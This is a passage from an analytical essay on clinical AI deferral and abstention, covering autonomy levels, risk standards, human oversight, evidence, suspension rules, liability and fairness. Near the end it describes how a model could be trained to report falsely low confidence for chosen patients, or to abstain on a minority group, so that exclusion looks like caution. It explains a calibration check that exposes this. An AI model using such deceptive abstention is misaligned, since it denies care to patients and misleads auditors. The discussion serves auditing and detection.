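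Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, offer a better classification, with five levels of autonomy: information (A0), advice (A1), action that a human confirms case by case (A2), action within set bounds without such confirmation (A3), and adaptive autonomous management (A4). They assign a level to each task and action in its workflow instead of to the whole product. Under this scheme, ChestLink would be at A3 when it signs off a normal report and at A1 when it marks suspected findings on a deferred film. Utah's prescription pilot would start at A2 and move to A3 once renewals reach the pharmacy before a physician sees them. Evidence that supports use at one level would not automatically support use at another.

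### Protective measure or information for the user?

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to consider ways of controlling a risk in this order:

1. Make the design itself safe.
2. Add protective measures to the device or its manufacture.
3. Give users safety information and, where appropriate, training.

The standard does not mention deferral, which could fall into the second category (protective measures) or the third (information), depending on what the software does. If the software cannot issue a report on a low-confidence film and sends the film straight to the worklist, the AI's answer never takes effect, whether or not anyone reads a warning. That works like an automatic cut-off and can reasonably be classed as a protective measure. If the software shows its answer with the words "low confidence", it only provides information,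 because the protection depends on the reader. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a monitor for brain-bleed software that also only provides information, since it estimates the AI's uncertainty while the radiologist reviews the scan.

Showing a message such as "the model defers to you" in place of the prediction stops clinicians from following the prediction, but whether they then assess the condition properly depends on how they understand the message.

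The standard also requires manufacturers to verify that each control is effective and to check whether it creates new risks, and these requirements matter more than the category. Jabbour and colleagues found signs of such a risk when clinicians missed more treatments after the AI deferred than they had without AI. A manufacturer that lists deferral as a risk control should therefore test it with clinicians as well as count the wrong answers it withholds.

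Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop*, an opinion piece from a regulatory consultancy, argues that clinician review has become a "crutch" that lets manufacturers move risk out of their products and onto users. ISO 14971 partly guards against this by ranking warnings last among the ways to control risk.

### The dispute over human oversight

Supporters of abstention point out that models often answer when they should not. In *Can AI Say "I Don't Know" in Clinical Medicine?*, Monnerat, a deputy editor at *The Lancet*, cites a test with 300 clinical vignettes in which language models accepted a false detail 50% to 82% of the time. Monnerat also highlights the advice in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article to "treat abstention as safety". KevinMD's *Why the safest medical AI knows when not to answer* (2026) adds that one clinical tool, UpToDate Expert AI, reportedly declined 19%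 of real clinical questions. An ordinary benchmark would count those refusals as failures, although some may have protected patients. The 19% is weak evidence on its own, because a tool could refuse that many questions at random without making its answers any safer.

Critics doubt that the clinician is a reliable safeguard. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to needless and harmful care. Overriding it means documenting and justifying the decision not to biopsy, and the specialist may be liable if the AI was right. Toro-Tobon argues that this arrangement shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, and that it assumes clinicians who are already short of time can reliably catch the errors of complex systems.

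According to HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in *The Lancet* that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to quick approval. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* says clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene before their review protects anyone.

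These critics are mainly concerned with clinicians who check AI outputs. Deferral reduces the amount of checking, but it can still shift responsibility. In the thousand-case example, deferral prevented 15 errors, but the clinician made 45 of the 65 that remained. Attributing each error to whoever decided last would put most of the blame on the clinician, while the vendor advertises a 2.9% error rate.

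Experiments support part of each argument. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong predictions made clinicians less accurate, as the critics would expect. Withholding those predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy, which supports abstention. But clinicians do not approve everything, since radiologists in German breast screening rejected more than half of the AI's safety-net alerts. How often they were right to reject them is not yet known.

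*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* tested a rule-based check on the outputs of clinical language models. Rule violations stayed below 6% for every model with a handoff step, but depended heavily on the model without one. Clinicians then reviewed 30 outputs that the check had allowed and found reasoning errors in five. The sample is small, so the true rate could be from about 6% to 35%. Even so, the handoff clearly did not make the remaining outputs safe to use without review.

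*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports studies in which AI outperformed physicians at diagnosis and treatment recommendations. If AI also outperforms physicians on the deferred cases, deferral will add errors. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports Parsons and Rodman's argument that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, because AI cannot accept risk or take responsibility for the outcome. A hospital may defer cases for this reason, but it should then say that the purpose is accountability and measure how many extra errors the policy causes.

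Critics rightly warn against assuming that clinicians will catch or correct the AI's mistakes. Regulators and hospitals should require anyone who sells deferral as a safety feature to show that clinicians do better than the model on the cases it passes to them.

### Evidence to demand

Berz notes that the NHS has identified 29 compliance steps for deploying AI, 20 of them legally necessary. For a deferral rule, a hospital also needs the following evidence.

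| Evidence | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Coverage and selective risk | Numbers of answers, missed diseases and false alarms, by site, type of equipment and patient group |
| Clinicians' errors on deferred cases | Decisions by clinicians who knew that the AI had deferred |
| Total error | A comparison with the hospital's current care, with missed diseases and false alarms shown separately |
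| Workload | Deferred cases per day, time spent on each, and waits at the busiest times |
| Audits of cleared cases | A random sample that clinicians check, and later diagnoses among cleared patients |
| Conditions for suspension | Limits set in advance, a named person who can stop the system, and a plan for working without it |

A silent trial at the hospital can supply the first item, but covering small groups takes a lot of data. To support a 1% limit on wrong answers with 95% confidence, the hospital needs 299 error-free answers in each group. If a group makes up 3% of the patients who receive an answer, that requires about 10,000 answered cases. To be 95% confident about ten groups at once, the hospital needs about 530 error-free answers in each. For rare groups the result will often be "not established", and the hospital can have the system defer those patients until there is more evidence.

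Results from another hospital are a poor substitute for local ones because the mix of patients affects both the risk and the correct answer for a given image. Humpherys and Jones give a hypothetical example of a model that classifies breast lesions as "probably benign" or "low suspicion". It gives one lesion a 70% probability of being "probably benign" and a 30% probability of being "low suspicion", which implies a 2.5% risk of cancer. Its developers trained it where 90% of lesions were "probably benign". In a clinic where only 60% are, the correct probabilities for the same image would be 28% and 72%, and the risk of cancer would be 4.6%.

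Hospitals should also ask what the deferral score measures. In a numerical example from Humpherys and Jones, a model is 70% confident in a mild diagnosis for each of two patients. The remaining 30% is assigned to another mild condition for one patient and to a deadly one for the other. Their risks of a bad outcome are 1.3% and 27.7%, but a threshold on the top probability would defer both patients or neither. A deferral rule has to use the probability of any disease dangerous enough to matter even when it is unlikely.

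Clinicians' past decisions are not enough to estimate their error rate on deferred cases, because deferral can change how people decide. The hospital should run the system with its real deferral message and compare the clinicians' decisions with confirmed diagnoses. If the model would get 20% of the deferred cases wrong and clinicians get 15% wrong, the hospital needs about 370 deferred cases for an 80% chance of showing that the clinicians do better.

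An absence of reported harm is weak evidence of safety. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found only two studies that specified safety outcomes in advance. Most studies relied on the absence of observed serious adverse events, which can miss delayed diagnoses and forgotten follow-up. The problem is worse when an AI advises against a test. If it says a patient does not need a blood culture and nobody takes one, there is no result to show whether it was wrong. *A protocol for retrospective evaluation of potential patient-level harms* discusses this difficulty for that kind of tool.

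### When to suspend the system

Coverage gives the quickest warning because a hospital can measure it without knowing the right answers. Suppose a hospital takes 500 X-rays a day and the software normally answers 350. Chance would rarely move that number by more than about 20, so a drop to 300 in one day suggests a new scanner, a software fault or a different group of patients. A sudden rise deserves the same attention. However, coverage can stay steady while the model makes confident mistakes more often, so the hospital also needs a limit on the mistakes found in audits.

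For example, a hospital that accepts a 1% miss rate could check 500 cleared cases a month and suspend the system if it finds 11 or more misses. This would happen by chance in roughly one month in 75 if the true rate were 1%, and in nearly nine months out of ten if it were 3%.

Suspension can be partial. Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending actions when the conditions that support them no longer hold. A hospital could stop the software from signing normal reports but keep its marks on suspicious films. This would move the software from A3 to A1.

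The hospital also needs enough staff to read every film if it suspends the software. If the software clears 20% of films, suspending it increases the radiologists' reading by a quarter. If it clears 56.7%, the share of mammograms tagged "normal" in the German study, their reading more than doubles. A hospital that has cut its reading capacity to match the lower workload may be unable to suspend the software after a failed audit. The contract and the staffing plan should therefore include spare capacity, even though this reduces the savings.

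### Two product claims

The British silent trial offers a useful example. Both of these claims are invented, and neither is the manufacturer's wording. The first is one the trial can support:

At five NHS hospital sites, the software classified 20% of adult chest X-rays as normal. Experts who reviewed its disagreements with radiologists' reports found that it had missed a clinically significant abnormality in 31 of those 12,422 X-rays (0.25%; 95% confidence interval 0.17% to 0.35%). Radiologists reported every X-ray during the trial.

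The trial cannot support the second:

> Our software safely reports one in five chest X-rays without a radiologist, with a miss rate of only 0.05%.

The 0.05% is a share of all the films in the trial, most of which a radiologist would still read. It is a count of disagreements, but the word "safely" implies a claim about patients. The trial did not count tumours that both the software and the radiologist missed, and every patient had a radiologist's report. The second claim also isn't restricted to similar hospitals or to the version of the software tested.

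The vendor could turn the first claim into a narrow guarantee that fewer than 0.4% of films cleared at similar hospitals will have a significant abnormality that a radiologist would have reported, provided the software and threshold stay the same. To claim that patients do as well without a radiologist, the vendor would have to follow patients whose films no radiologist had read and compare them with patients in ordinary care.

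### Liability for a case the AI did not defer

Suppose the software clears a patient's X-ray, no radiologist reads it, and a year later a doctor finds a tumour that was visible on that X-ray. The patient has no radiologist to sue, so the claim would probably be against the hospital, the manufacturer or both.

Berz explains how English negligence law would apply to the hospital. The patient must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the care was unreasonable and that it caused the harm. Since *Bolam* (1957), doctors have a defence if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did. Since *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also be logically defensible. Berz argues that responsibility should depend on institutional validation and explainability, not on statistical performance alone.

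Berz writes mainly about AI that advises a doctor, but the argument seems to apply even more strongly when the AI acts alone, because the hospital chose the product, its threshold and the patients it covers. A low average error rate would not protect a hospital that used the software on children when the manufacturer had tested it only on adults, or that ignored poor audit results. A single miss would not prove negligence, since even a well-run system with a 0.25% miss rate produces 25 misses in 10,000 cleared films.

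Manufacturers' liability is also changing in the EU. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Under it, a patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that anyone was careless.

A patient who brings a claim needs to know what the software did. Berz argues that courts may draw adverse inferences when a party fails to preserve or disclose information it controlled. The AI Act will require hospitals to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but a missed cancer can easily take longer to appear. A hospital should keep the score, threshold and software version for as long as it keeps the image.

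Berz says that a hospital may have to tell patients if it knows that an AI system is less reliable for their group. The duty may not arise if nobody has tested the system on that group. A hospital could therefore reduce its legal exposure by not testing, which is a strong reason for regulators to require results for each patient group.

Deferral removes one of the risks in Toro-Tobon's thyroid example, because a specialist who never sees a prediction cannot be blamed for overriding it. But the prediction may still be in the logs. If the specialist misses a cancer that the model had predicted, the patient's lawyer will ask why the system withheld the prediction. This would not be rare, since the invented model was correct in 240 of the 300 cases it deferred. The hospital's best answer would be evidence, collected beforehand, that clinicians decide better without seeing such predictions.

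### Abstaining to avoid some patients

A vendor can lower its model's error rate by having the model abstain on patients it handles badly. Suppose a model gets 3% of 900 patients wrong and 15% of another 100, who belong to a minority group. That is 42 errors, or 4.2%, so it fails a 4% limit. If it abstains on the whole minority group, its selective risk falls to 3% and it passes with 90% coverage. The published figures would look excellent even though the product no longer serves that group.

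Developers can also use abstention to deceive. Rabanser has described how a developer could train a model to report low confidence for chosen people while still predicting the right label, so that refusing to serve them looks like caution. A calibration check can expose this. If a model reports 55% confidence for a group but is correct for 95% of them, its reported confidence is artificially low. To check this, an auditor needs the predictions the system withheld as well as those it gave.

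Insurers could misuse uncertainty too. Humpherys and Jones describe a hypothetical patient with chest pain whose most likely diagnosis is acid reflux, at 52%. Three dangerous conditions together have a probability of 30%, and the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days is 5.6%. An insurer that covers a scan when this risk is at least 2% should pay. But if its system receives only the two mild diagnoses and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%, it calculates a risk of 0.1% and the insurer refuses. The insurer would also refuse if it required a serious diagnosis to be more likely than not.

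Humpherys and Jones propose reporting the missing probability. If the insurer knows that 30% of the probability belongs to unlisted conditions with risks between 10% and 50%, it can calculate that the patient's overall risk is between 3.1% and 15.1%, and approve the scan. Regulators should also forbid insurers and hospitals to treat an abstention as a negative result, because an insurer that pays only after a confident AI diagnosis would refuse every patient on whom the AI abstains. Federal guidance for Medicare Advantage, the private version of America's public insurance for older people, allows algorithms to assist an individual decision about medical need but not to replace it.

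Lower coverage for one group can be justified. If a model is unreliable for patients with a rare condition, deferring more of them may protect them, as long as a clinician sees them promptly. A hospital can check whether it does by comparing waiting times and final errors between groups, with deferred patients included. If one group waits three weeks longer for a decision, the hospital should add clinicians or stop using the system for everyone until it can offer that group equivalent care.
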